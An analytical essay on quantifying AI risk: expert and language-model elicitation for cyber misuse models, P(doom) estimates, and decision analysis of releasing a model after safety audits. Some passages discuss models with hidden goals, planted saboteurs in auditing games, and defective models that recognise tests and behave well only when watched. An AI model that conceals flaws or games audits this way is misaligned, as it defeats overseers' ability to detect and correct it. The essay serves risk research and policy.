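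The researchers start by choosing scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. Their categories allow 560 combinations, so they keep a small set that are realistic, mostly familiar from past attacks, and likely to change if attackers use AI. They then split each scenario into four parameters:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

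The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each stage of the attack, because an attacker has to complete them all. Splitting an attack into more stages makes each one easier to judge and to match with a test. But an expert who judges the attack as a whole can allow for routes that nobody has written down, which a detailed model leaves out.

The third step is to estimate each parameter for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. The researchers base these estimates mainly on records of past attacks, and a cybersecurity expert reviews the result. To test one reviewer, they secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities and the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This miniature auditing game tested only one person, but other studies could easily copy it.

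Next, the researchers link each parameter in the risk model that AI might change to a measurable quantity, called a key risk indicator. Experiments that compare people working with and without AI would give the most direct evidence, but they are expensive and soon go out of date, so the researchers use benchmarks. They choose ones that other researchers take seriously, that resemble a stage of the attack, and that the best models are still far from completing.

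The fifth step relies most on expert judgement. For each parameter, experts look at about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they estimate what the parameter's value would be if that task were the hardest an AI system could reliably solve. Their estimates form a curve that converts a benchmark score into a parameter value, so anyone can use the curve for a new model without bringing the experts back together.

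Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the parameters. With invented numbers and no uncertainty, the calculation looks like this:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 20 | 25 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 7% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| Expected yearly harm | $20 million | $46.2 million |

No parameter rises by more than 40%, but the expected harm more than doubles because the increases multiply. Errors also multiply, so if the experts overestimated each of the four numbers by 20%, they would overestimate the harm by a factor of about two.

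The simulation draws all its values from one expert at a time, and this choice can greatly affect the estimate. Suppose one expert thinks AI will double all four parameters and another thinks it will change none. The first predicts a 16-fold increase and the second predicts no change (a factor of 1), so the average is a factor of 8.5. If the simulation mixed their answers parameter by parameter, the average would fall to about 5, and most of the simulated outcomes would lie between the two predictions, which neither expert expects.

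Murray and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. The experts estimate averages, so the method probably understates risks that depend on a few enormous disasters. The model doesn't account for a higher chance of success attracting more attackers. It also favours familiar kinds of attack over new ones, which the researchers defend on the grounds that they are looking only a year ahead. This defence is reasonable for fraud, but not for AI systems escaping human control, for which there is no history to provide a baseline.

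### From benchmark scores to estimated losses

The mapping study, a pilot from early 2025, tested only one link in this chain. Its experts estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed at writing and deploying malicious software, one stage of an attack on a large company. They started from a baseline of 25% without AI. The indicator was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. The organisers ranked five of the puzzles by the fastest human team's time, which ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours.

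The experts thought that the AI models of the time would raise the chance to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%. The second range is wide because the experts worked in two groups that reached different conclusions. One group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a great deal. The other thought that puzzles are isolated problems and that real attacks are much messier.

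In the published estimates for the fourth puzzle, the three experts in the more worried group first gave 40%, 55% and 60%, then 55%, 60% and 60% after discussion. The two in the other group went from 32% and 35% to 33% each. Discussion moved the experts in each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups' averages from about 18 percentage points to 25. Anyone who had run only one of the groups would have seen a fairly confident panel, with no sign that another panel would disagree.

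Only five complete sets of answers remained after some experts left early and the organisers excluded two who had misunderstood the question, and the experts had just 15 minutes for each puzzle. Even so, Murray and colleagues seem right to conclude that the largest uncertainty may be about which measurements matter in the real world, more than about how AI systems score on them. In other words, the experts disagreed about construct validity, and more puzzles of the same kind would not have settled the disagreement.

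Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, then applied the full method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by governments. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. This was a convenience sample, so its average does not represent the profession. The experts all worked on a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. It had ten parameters with five capability levels each, so each expert had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then revisit them all after a discussion.

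The experts expected AI to increase losses from ransomware, and more so as it improved, but they differed widely on how much. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. In their combined distribution, at least three quarters of the simulated outcomes were below the average, because a few very large ones pulled it up.

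The researchers also checked whether experts who disagreed with the group were less certain. The correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and their distance from the group's average was between 0.08 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. One expert gave an estimate for a world with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing. Another gave the same answer for every level of capability.

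For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to estimate the effect of AI while playing five different cybersecurity experts. The risk models implied that the best AI of late 2025 had raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for amateur phishing. Expected losses were higher still for an AI system that could complete every benchmark task.

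In the two exceptions, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI seemed to reduce the risk. The simulated experts argued that unreliable tools would get in the way of skilled attackers, which is possible, but part of the fall came from the arithmetic. For quantities, the researchers used a distribution with this average:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline estimate for a parameter has a most likely value of 10 and a range of 0 to 100, which gives an average of about 23. If a language model raises the most likely value to 12 but narrows the range to between 5 and 20, the average falls to about 12. The risk model would then use an average almost half as large, even though the parameter's most likely value had risen. Anyone using the method should check that a fall in estimated risk doesn't come from a narrower range.

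People and language models both estimated one scenario, and the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the models' estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and publish them so that other experts can say which ones are wrong. The figures assume that a model's safeguards don't stop attackers from using it, and that defenders don't improve. FAR.AI's estimates of what it costs to get past a model's safeguards could help replace the first assumption.

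### Can language models replace the panel?

If language models could stand in for experts, a study that takes months would take hours, and a developer could repeat it for every new model. Lorenz and Fritz tested whether the models' estimates would be any good. In their study, five copies of a model play different experts, another copy acts as the facilitator, and the panel gives its estimates in rounds. Fritz also co-authored the cyber study, so the two projects are not fully independent.

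Nobody knows the true chance that a hypothetical criminal group will succeed, so the researchers tested the panels on quantities that could be checked. They hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark and asked the panel to predict it from the other agents' scores. Across three benchmarks, the predictions of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the real scores at 0.91 to 0.98. They were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for always guessing the mean of the other scores. Most of this accuracy disappeared when the researchers concealed the agents' names, which shows that the panels relied on prior information about each agent.

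This is a good result, but on an easier problem than estimating risk. Someone who knows that one model is generally stronger than another can predict a benchmark score quite well, but can't use that knowledge to predict how many criminals will take up ransomware.

Lorenz and Fritz therefore also compared the panels with human ones. On the questions from the pilot, GPT-5.1 differed from the more worried group by 5.0 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 4.1 by 12.8. The two human groups differed by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1 must have differed from the more sceptical group by at least 11.6. This puts its estimates closer to one side of an unsettled dispute.

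The comparison with the ransomware study was more useful because it exposed a misreading of the question. The language models' estimates of the ransom fell below the baseline. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that the ransom is $550,000 when they do. The models' written reasons showed that most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two and started from $165,000, but the question was only about victims who pay. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median. The misreading had lowered the starting figure by 70%. The largest gap that the earlier study found between its own language models and its experts was also 70%, so the same mistake may explain part of that gap.

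The panels were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Depending on the benchmark, their plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time. Having one model play different experts also added little variety. In the first round, different characters played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, which fell to 0.5 after the discussion. Different models playing the same character differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 after the discussion. A panel of five copies of one model is therefore closer to one expert asked five times than to five experts, and an organiser would learn more by using models from several companies.

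Lorenz and Fritz found a similar problem outside AI when they used language models to repeat a well-known study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050, under high warming, the models' median estimate was about 65 millimetres and the human experts' was 120. The gap was largest on the questions the experts found hardest, where decision-makers most need help.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

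Models of ransomware don't cover the possibility that worries many people most, a disaster that kills a large part of humanity. Researchers and journalists usually ask people directly for the probability of such a disaster, often called P(doom).

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, makes the most systematic attempt to turn expert judgement into estimates of AI risk. According to insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, the institute asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific predictions about AI, then measures their accuracy over time. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that its experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe, defined as the death of at least 10% of the world's population, at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

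In September 2026 the institute also began publishing weekly forecasts by a group of AI models, which search the web and explain their answers. Their estimates are similar to the experts'. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports them as less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050, compared with 8.5% by 2050 for a catastrophe from any cause. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the models can read the experts' forecasts. Developers also can't yet rule out that AI systems have hidden goals, which makes the models a somewhat awkward source for estimates of AI risk.

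Other estimates are much higher. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports an estimate by Evan Hubinger for the next decade. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said 25%, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a Delphi study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which 272 experts completed three rounds in late 2025 and judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.

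Much of the gap between 0.3% and 10% comes from different definitions of catastrophe. The MIT study counts more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The Forecasting Research Institute requires more than 800 million deaths. By some estimates, cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so AI could meet the MIT study's definition through financial losses alone.

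The MIT answers are also hard to combine into one overall estimate. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and were independent, there would be an 85% chance that at least one of them did. If they would all happen together or not at all, the chance would be only 10%. The experts rated the risks separately, so their answers don't show how closely they thought the risks were linked.

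Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a concerned group put the probability of human extinction due to AI by 2100 at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* (Hanania) cites a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of researchers put the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more.

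Estimates also depend on who is asked. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) contrasts nine forecasters, who in 2023 gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200, with a larger study of superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) and other experts, which put the chance of extinction by AI this century at 0.38%. Superforecasters earned their record mostly on political and economic questions with answers due within a year or two, and there is little evidence that it carries over to AI or to events decades away. AI specialists know the subject better, but people who expect a disaster may be more likely to go into AI safety.

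A stated probability often depends on a condition that is left out when someone copies the number into a table. For their 2022 forecast of when alignment would be solved, Kran and his co-authors at Apart Research averaged the P(doom) of 24 researchers and got 28.73%. One of the people they quoted objected that his 30% referred to one specific way of building advanced AI, under assumptions that left out two major reasons for optimism. For the broader case, he would have said something like 10%.

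The same post proposed using expert judgement to decide when alignment counts as solved. A panel of 15 recognised experts would estimate the chance that advanced AI built with a proposed solution would increase human flourishing, assuming nobody deliberately misused it. The solution would pass if their average estimate exceeded a set level, such as 75%, 85% or 95%. This procedure gives "solved" a definition, but an average can hide disagreement. If nine experts said 99% and six said 55%, the average would be about 81%, and the solution would pass at the lowest level even though six experts thought success only slightly more likely than failure. A rule based on the most worried experts would be safer, but a single stubborn member could then block any solution.

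### Is it worth stating such a number?

An essay in the Breakthrough Journal, a magazine that generally favours new technology, argues that the debate over P(doom) has crowded out careful study of the risks. Its writers, who spent much of their careers examining predictions of environmental collapse, want people to look at the path to each disaster and the assumptions behind each number. They think new risks usually look much like old ones when studied this way. They also object to treating extinction as the standard. They note that a RAND study ruled out extinction by nuclear war only because there are too few warheads, and that such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people.

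The essay's argument is weaker where it calls misalignment "incoherent" on the grounds that people use the word both for a model that follows an instruction to make a weapon and for one that ignores its instructions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* avoids this problem by defining safety and alignment separately. The essay also says that every prominent incident has involved a model under test, not a released product. That is true of the Hugging Face attack, but the agents attacked a real company.

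*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that its writers republished in 2026, makes a narrower criticism. It argues that people tend to trust a number more than a vague warning because most published probabilities come from a tested method, such as a weather model. Estimates of extinction by AI do not, so the number makes a guess look more reliable than it is. A government that restricts what people may do should be able to explain its reasons, which it can't do if they rest on a guess. The essay doesn't object to forecasting as such, and one of its writers advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

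People who defend such numbers reply that a probability can express how strongly someone believes something, even with no record of similar events. As Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains, this view requires only that a person's probabilities be consistent with one another. This makes P(doom) meaningful, but it is a very low standard, because someone can be consistent and still completely wrong. Engineers who study the same bridge should reach similar estimates of the chance that it will collapse, whereas people who read the same evidence about AI can give answers hundreds of times apart.

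A better defence of numerical estimates is that the alternatives also contain a judgement. Two people who both call a risk "serious" may mean 1% and 30%, and they won't discover the disagreement until they give numbers. A government that ignores a risk because nobody can estimate it is acting as if the risk were close to zero. The number often doesn't need to be precise. One of Hanania's readers thought that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction would justify very similar policies, since either is far too high. That is a good argument for giving a rough range, but it doesn't justify adjusting a policy because the average estimate has moved from 2% to 3%.

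Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests giving more than one number. In his example, someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those sides, the chance of rolling a star might be a third. But the evidence guarantees only one star, so their belief in a star should be 1/6. Up to four sides could have a star, so its plausibility is 4/6. The gap between belief and plausibility measures their ignorance.

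Lohn applies this to AI by splitting an expert's view into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, which together add up to 1. An expert who says 25% might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, or might mean 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. Both imply the same probability, because the evidence for a catastrophe is a quarter of all the evidence:

0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75) = 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.003) = 0.25

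The first expert thinks they understand the risk fairly well, while the second has almost no evidence either way. A policymaker should want to know which kind of expert they are hearing from, because research could change the second expert's mind much more easily. But a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7% are compatible with almost any policy, so whoever has to decide will still need to choose a probability, or at least act as if they had.

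### Which parts can be checked

Harford points out that forecasters normally earn trust by making a precise prediction, setting a deadline and waiting, which is not a satisfactory way to test a prediction that everyone will die. A decade without a catastrophe would also be weak evidence about which forecaster is right. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe in the next decade, another gives 1%, and someone thinks each is equally likely to be right. If no catastrophe occurs, that person should be only about 52% confident in the optimist, because both forecasters expected that outcome.

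Smaller events are much more informative. If the same two forecasters gave 10% and 1% to each of 50 independent smaller disasters, and five of them happened, the evidence would favour the pessimist by more than 1,000 to 1. This is a good reason for the Forecasting Research Institute to ask its AI models about a range of losses, starting at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds. The MIT panel's forecasts will be testable too. By 2030 it should be fairly clear whether AI has caused $100 billion in losses of a particular kind, although people will argue about how much of the damage AI caused.

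A risk model with several parameters is easier to check than a single probability. Researchers can compare its estimate of the number of ransomware attacks with police and insurance records, and run experiments to measure how much AI helps people with one stage of an attack. A numerical prediction is also easier to disprove than a claim that losses will rise "significantly". If a model predicts that AI will increase losses tenfold and losses barely change, something in the model is wrong, and checking the parameters separately helps researchers find the error.

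Organisers can check immediately whether an expert's estimates are consistent. An expert is inconsistent if they give extinction a higher probability than the death of a tenth of humanity, or a catastrophe by 2030 a higher probability than one by 2050. Organisers can also ask the same question in two forms, as Lorenz and Fritz did with the ransom, and see whether the answers agree.

Estimating the risk of extinction from that of smaller disasters remains a matter of judgement. Smaller disasters are a useful guide to extinction risk only if the two have the same causes. A forecaster who is good at predicting thefts and outages may understand how criminals use AI but have no special insight into whether AI systems will one day act together against people.

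## What does Hubbard's method show when applied to a decision about releasing an AI model?

A developer may be able to decide whether to release a model even if experts never agree on the probability of a disaster. The same choice can be best across much of the range of their estimates, and Hubbard's method gives a way to check whether it is.

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has finished a new model and must either release it now or delay. Releasing gains $200 million if the model is sound and loses $10 billion if it has a hidden defect. Delay is worth zero. The developer's experts put the chance of a defect at 5%.

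- Release: 95% × $200 million − 5% × $10 billion = −$310 million
- Delay: $0

The developer should delay, even though the model has a 95% chance of being sound. If it is sound, the delay wastes $200 million, so the expected opportunity loss of delaying is $190 million. Perfect information is worth $190 million because it would remove that loss. Without more information, releasing makes sense only if the chance of a defect is below about 2%.

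### What an audit is worth

Suppose the developer can audit the model first. The audit has a sensitivity of 80%, and it also raises a false alarm about 10% of sound models. If the developer releases the model only after a clean result:

value of the audit = 95% × 90% × $200 million − 5% × 20% × $10 billion = $171 million − $100 million = $71 million

A clean result lowers the chance of a defect from 5% to about 1.2%, which is low enough to release.

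With a sensitivity of 60%, the audit misses twice as many defects, and the expected loss from them rises to $200 million. A clean result now lowers the chance of a defect only to 2.3%, so the developer would delay the release anyway. The audit is then worth nothing, because it can't change the decision. In this example, it has value only if its sensitivity is above about 66%.

Each percentage point of sensitivity above the threshold is worth $5 million, but an improvement that stays below it, such as from 30% to 60%, is worth nothing for this decision. Research that raised sensitivity from 60% to 90% would be worth $121 million. Work on auditing could therefore look useless for years before sensitivity passes the threshold and further improvements become very valuable.

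Two audits that are worthless alone can be valuable together. If each catches 60% of defects and has a 10% false alarm rate, and their errors are independent, only 16% of defects get past both. Releasing the model only when both audits are clean is then worth about $74 million. If both audits miss the same defects, the second adds nothing.

The developer may also not know how sensitive its audit is. Suppose the sensitivity is equally likely to be 30% or 90%. The average is 60%, so the developer would delay the release whatever the audit found. An auditing game could show which figure is right. The audit is worth $121 million if the sensitivity is 90% and nothing if it is 30%, so learning which is right is worth about $60 million.

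A high score on a safety benchmark would help the developer much less. Suppose the model refuses 99% of harmful requests, and the developer thinks 95% of sound models and 90% of defective ones would do at least as well. The score lowers the estimated chance of a defect only from 5% to 4.7%, so the developer still delays. A score of 99.9% would be no better if a defective model could reach it too. For this decision, the audit's sensitivity matters far more than the model's score. A benchmark could matter if defective models did much worse on it than sound ones, but the developer would then need to know its sensitivity, as with an audit.

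### Do published indicators report it?

Refusal rates, company grades, public rankings and incident counts describe a model or a company, but a reader generally can't tell from them how often a defective model would have produced the same result. Hubbard's measurement inversion would lead one to expect this kind of gap.

Auditing games are the main exception, and most of the published rates fall short of 66%. Anthropic's investigator agents reached 42% at best, and the best set of tools on AuditBench averaged 58%. Anthropic's pre-release methods caught every overt saboteur, but there were only three. In the first two studies, an audit succeeds only if the auditor identifies the flaw. Auditors might notice that something is wrong more often than they can identify it, and noticing may be enough to justify delaying a release.

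False alarms get even less attention. Every model in AuditBench has a planted flaw, so the results can't show how often an auditor would flag a sound model. Anthropic's saboteur study included two harmless models and flagged neither, but two cases can't rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

Evaluation awareness could also undermine a good audit. In the example, an audit with a sensitivity of 80% drops below the threshold if a defective model recognises it more than about 18% of the time and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Anthropic found signs that recognising a test had affected Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of its audit transcripts. The margin for error is therefore small, although those were ordinary audits and the model may be sound.

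Laws may soon require more testing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that Congress require risk assessments and outside audits of frontier models. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi supports the idea but doubts that such tests would have "teeth", and worries that a company could write one report for the law and another for its own use. A requirement to publish how many planted defects an audit caught, and how many sound models it wrongly flagged, would be harder to satisfy with careful wording.

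### Changing the numbers

An invented example is only useful if its conclusions survive other inventions. This table keeps the $200 million gain and the 10% rate of false alarms, and varies the chance of a defect and the size of the loss:

| Chance of a defect | Loss | Best choice without an audit | Value of an audit with 80% sensitivity | Sensitivity an audit needs to be worth anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
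| 1% | $1 billion | Release | Nothing | None is enough |
| 1% | $10 billion | Release | $60 million | 20% |
| 1% | $100 billion | Delay | Nothing | 82% |
| 5% | $1 billion | Release | $21 million | 38% |
| 5% | $10 billion | Delay | $71 million | 66% |
| 5% | $100 billion | Delay | Nothing | 97% |
| 20% | $1 billion | Delay | $104 million | 28% |
| 20% | $10 billion | Delay | Nothing | 93% |
| 20% | $100 billion | Delay | Nothing | 99% |

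The advice to delay no longer holds, and neither does the 66% threshold. In the top row, the developer would release the model even after an alarm, because most alarms are false and the loss is fairly small. As the expected loss grows, the required audit sensitivity approaches 100%. No realistic audit will justify a release at that point, so the developer needs to make defects rarer or less harmful.

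The importance of sensitivity holds up better, but it depends on what the developer would do without an audit. Once an audit is good enough to affect the decision, raising its sensitivity by one percentage point is worth 1% of the expected loss from a defect, and lowering its false-alarm rate by one percentage point is worth 1% of the expected gain from a sound model. The expected loss is larger than the expected gain exactly when the developer would delay without an audit. So sensitivity matters more than false alarms to a developer inclined to delay, and less to one inclined to release.

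The same policy can be best across a wide range of starting probabilities. With a $10 billion loss and the 80% audit, the best policy is to release after a clean result and delay after an alarm for any starting probability between about 0.25% and 8.3%, so two experts whose estimates were thirty times apart could still agree on what to do. With a sensitivity of 60%, that range shrinks to between 0.33% and 4.3%, and with 95% its upper end rises to about 26%. A better audit therefore also makes some disagreements about the starting probability irrelevant to the decision.

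The assumption that delay is worth zero also needs checking, because a company may lose customers while it waits. If delay cost $50 million, a clean audit would need a sensitivity of only 57% to justify release. Delay can also be worth more than zero, because the developer can use the time to find and repair a defect. Amodei argues that developers' choices change the size of the risk, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice "with some fixed, random probability of disaster". If the developer could repair any defect and then release a sound model for a gain of $150 million, releasing now would make sense only after a clean audit with a sensitivity above about 92%.

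The effect of delaying a release depends partly on what rivals do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If all American companies held back their releases, Chinese developers would have less to learn from, so the gap might not close. Delay therefore looks less harmful for the United States as a whole, but a company that delayed while its American competitors carried on would still lose ground.

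Delay may also fail to prevent the harm. A LessWrong commenter on Amodei's essay gave an example in which advanced AI has an 80% chance of going well if a careful company builds it quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. If the careful company stopped alone and the rival built it instead, the chance of disaster would double from 20% to 40%. This result depends on the company's opinion of its own carefulness, which it has strong reasons to overrate.

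### Anthropic's training delay

Developers do face such choices. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over its researchers' safety concerns. Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June that year, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably cost it a significant part of its lead.

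In November, Anthropic announced a delay at an earlier stage, putting off pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main reasons were to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), smaller-scale research continued, and the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January.

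An outsider can fill in very few of the example's numbers for this decision. The closest thing to a starting probability is a verbal rating. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive unpublished data, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were "low", though METR thinks the models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Most people would call both 1% and 5% low, but in the example the developer should release at 1% and delay at 5%.

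Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports an estimate of how far the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. In the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, a six-week pause in pretraining, with the company's other research continuing, postponed them by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low, but it implies that about 94% of the pause would not delay dangerous capabilities. The likely reason is the same overhang that Larsen and colleagues expect from a limit on pretraining.

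The model gives much larger effects for a waiting period, in which a company may not use each new model for capabilities research for some time. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland reports that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The two sets of results are consistent, but this is little evidence that the model is right, since both come from it.

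These are all estimates of *when* a capability will arrive, which fits the AI Futures Project's idea of pacing. *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating the time at which AI systems above a given level of capability are developed. But Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks for security and alignment, and these estimates don't measure whether the next model will be safer as a result. In the invented example, cutting the chance of a defect from 5% to 4% would add about $22 million to the value of releasing after a clean audit, even if the date had barely moved. Estimating that benefit would require measuring alignment and security before and after the delay.

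Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's figure, because six weeks can be a large part of one company's lead and still make almost no difference to when the world gets dangerous AI.

Outsiders also have trouble confirming that the delay happened. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that Anthropic's October filing to go public had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month". The filing is some evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement in it would carry legal risk, but it also comes from the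 company.

### Prices, irreversibility and missing data

The example assumes that a defect costs $10 billion, but much of the harm from a dangerous model might have no agreed price. For deaths, US agencies use a value of somewhat more than $10 million for each one that a regulation prevents. At $10 million per death, a loss of $10 billion corresponds to 1,000 deaths, and a million deaths to a loss of $10 trillion. At that larger loss, the developer should release the model without an audit only if the chance of a defect were below about 1 in 50,000. If the chance were initially 5%, the developer would need an audit that caught 99.97% of defects. Whether a million deaths is exactly a thousand times as bad as a thousand deaths is a moral question, and some people would say it is more than that because a society might not recover.

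The result also depends on whose losses are counted. A company worth $3 billion can't lose $10 billion, because it would go bankrupt first. For the company, the expected value of releasing the model is 95% × $200 million − 5% × $3 billion = $40 million, even though the expected result for everyone together is a loss of $310 million. So a company could apply Hubbard's method perfectly and still reach the wrong answer for the public, unless insurance or a regulator made it count the losses beyond its own $3 billion.

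Irreversible choices need a further adjustment. A developer that delays can still release the model next month, but one that releases the model's weights can never get them back. Suppose the chance of a defect is only 1%, so that releasing now is worth $98 million, while waiting for the 80% audit and releasing after a clean result is worth $158 million. The developer should then wait if waiting costs less than $60 million, but it would miss this if it only asked whether an immediate release would make money on average.

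The type of release can also change the answer. If the developer runs the model on its own servers and can withdraw it once the defect appears, the loss might be $2 billion instead of $10 billion. An immediate release with a 5% chance of a defect is then worth $90 million. If anyone can download the model, the full loss applies and the same release is worth −$310 million. Extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to learn from it and any finite price on it is hard to defend.

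Finally, there may be no data for the starting probability. If developers had released 100 comparable models without a $10 billion disaster, the rule of three would put the chance of one at no more than about 3% for each release. Even with this generous assumption, the developer couldn't decide from the record alone, because the chance could be on either side of 2%, the threshold above which it should delay the release. Newer models may also differ from those in the record.

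### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Analysts call uncertainty *deep* when people don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how likely its possible futures are, or how to value the results. Decisions about advanced AI often involve deep uncertainty. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, while Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. They disagree about how hard alignment is and how governments would behave, and no single percentage would express this disagreement.

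In 2003, Robert Lempert and two co-authors at RAND set out a way to make decisions in these conditions, and planners of water supplies and flood defences have since used similar methods. In decision-making under deep uncertainty, analysts take several possible choices, calculate how each would turn out under many different assumptions, often thousands, and look for one that does tolerably well under nearly all of them. They then work out which assumptions would make it fail, and try to improve it. The more usual approach is to agree on probabilities first and then calculate the best choice.

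One common test is regret, the difference between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded under the same assumptions. These are the values of three choices in the release example, in millions of dollars, if nobody can agree whether the chance of a defect is 0.1%, 5% or 20%:

| Chance of a defect | Release now | Delay | Audit (80% sensitivity), then release if clean |
|---|---|---|---|
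| 0.1% | 190 | 0 | 178 |
| 5% | −310 | 0 | 71 |
| 20% | −1,840 | 0 | −256 |
| Largest regret | 1,840 | 190 | 256 |

Releasing now is by far the riskiest choice. Delay has the smallest worst-case regret, which is the $190 million gain lost by holding back a model that was almost certainly sound. If the audit had 90% sensitivity, its largest regret would fall to $56 million and auditing would be the best choice by this test. The audit's sensitivity therefore matters even when nobody will commit to a probability.

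The approach isn't guaranteed to find the best choice. Someone who is confident that the chance of a defect is 0.1% will see delay as a waste of $190 million, and they may be right. Unlike Hubbard's calculation, the approach also doesn't produce a single price for a measurement, so it is harder to say how much a developer should spend on finding out more.

This approach still relies on probabilities to some extent, because somebody has to judge roughly which assumptions are plausible enough to include. If the analysts replace 20% with 10% in the table, the largest regret from the 80% audit drops to $38 million, and the audit beats delay. Anyone who wants a particular answer can often get it by adding or removing an extreme case. If the list includes extinction, the most cautious choice nearly always wins, whatever it costs. This sensitivity to the list seems to me the most serious weakness,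 and publishing all the assumptions so that critics can change them only partly fixes it.

People sometimes use the same reasoning less formally. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan think it is too early to know whether automated AI research will be dangerous enough to justify slowing down. They want the US government to take "low-regret" steps now, meaning steps that would have few downsides if the risks proved overblown, so that it could slow development later if necessary. This makes sense as long as the steps do have few downsides and there is still time to act once the danger is clear.

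Flood planners have dealt with the timing by agreeing in advance on what would make them change their plans. London's long-term plan for tidal flooding contains several possible sequences of works, and the planners monitor sea level and other indicators to decide when to move from one to another. A developer could do something similar by releasing a model to a few customers first and writing down which findings would make it withdraw the model. This would work only if the findings appeared before the harm and the developer had kept the weights private.
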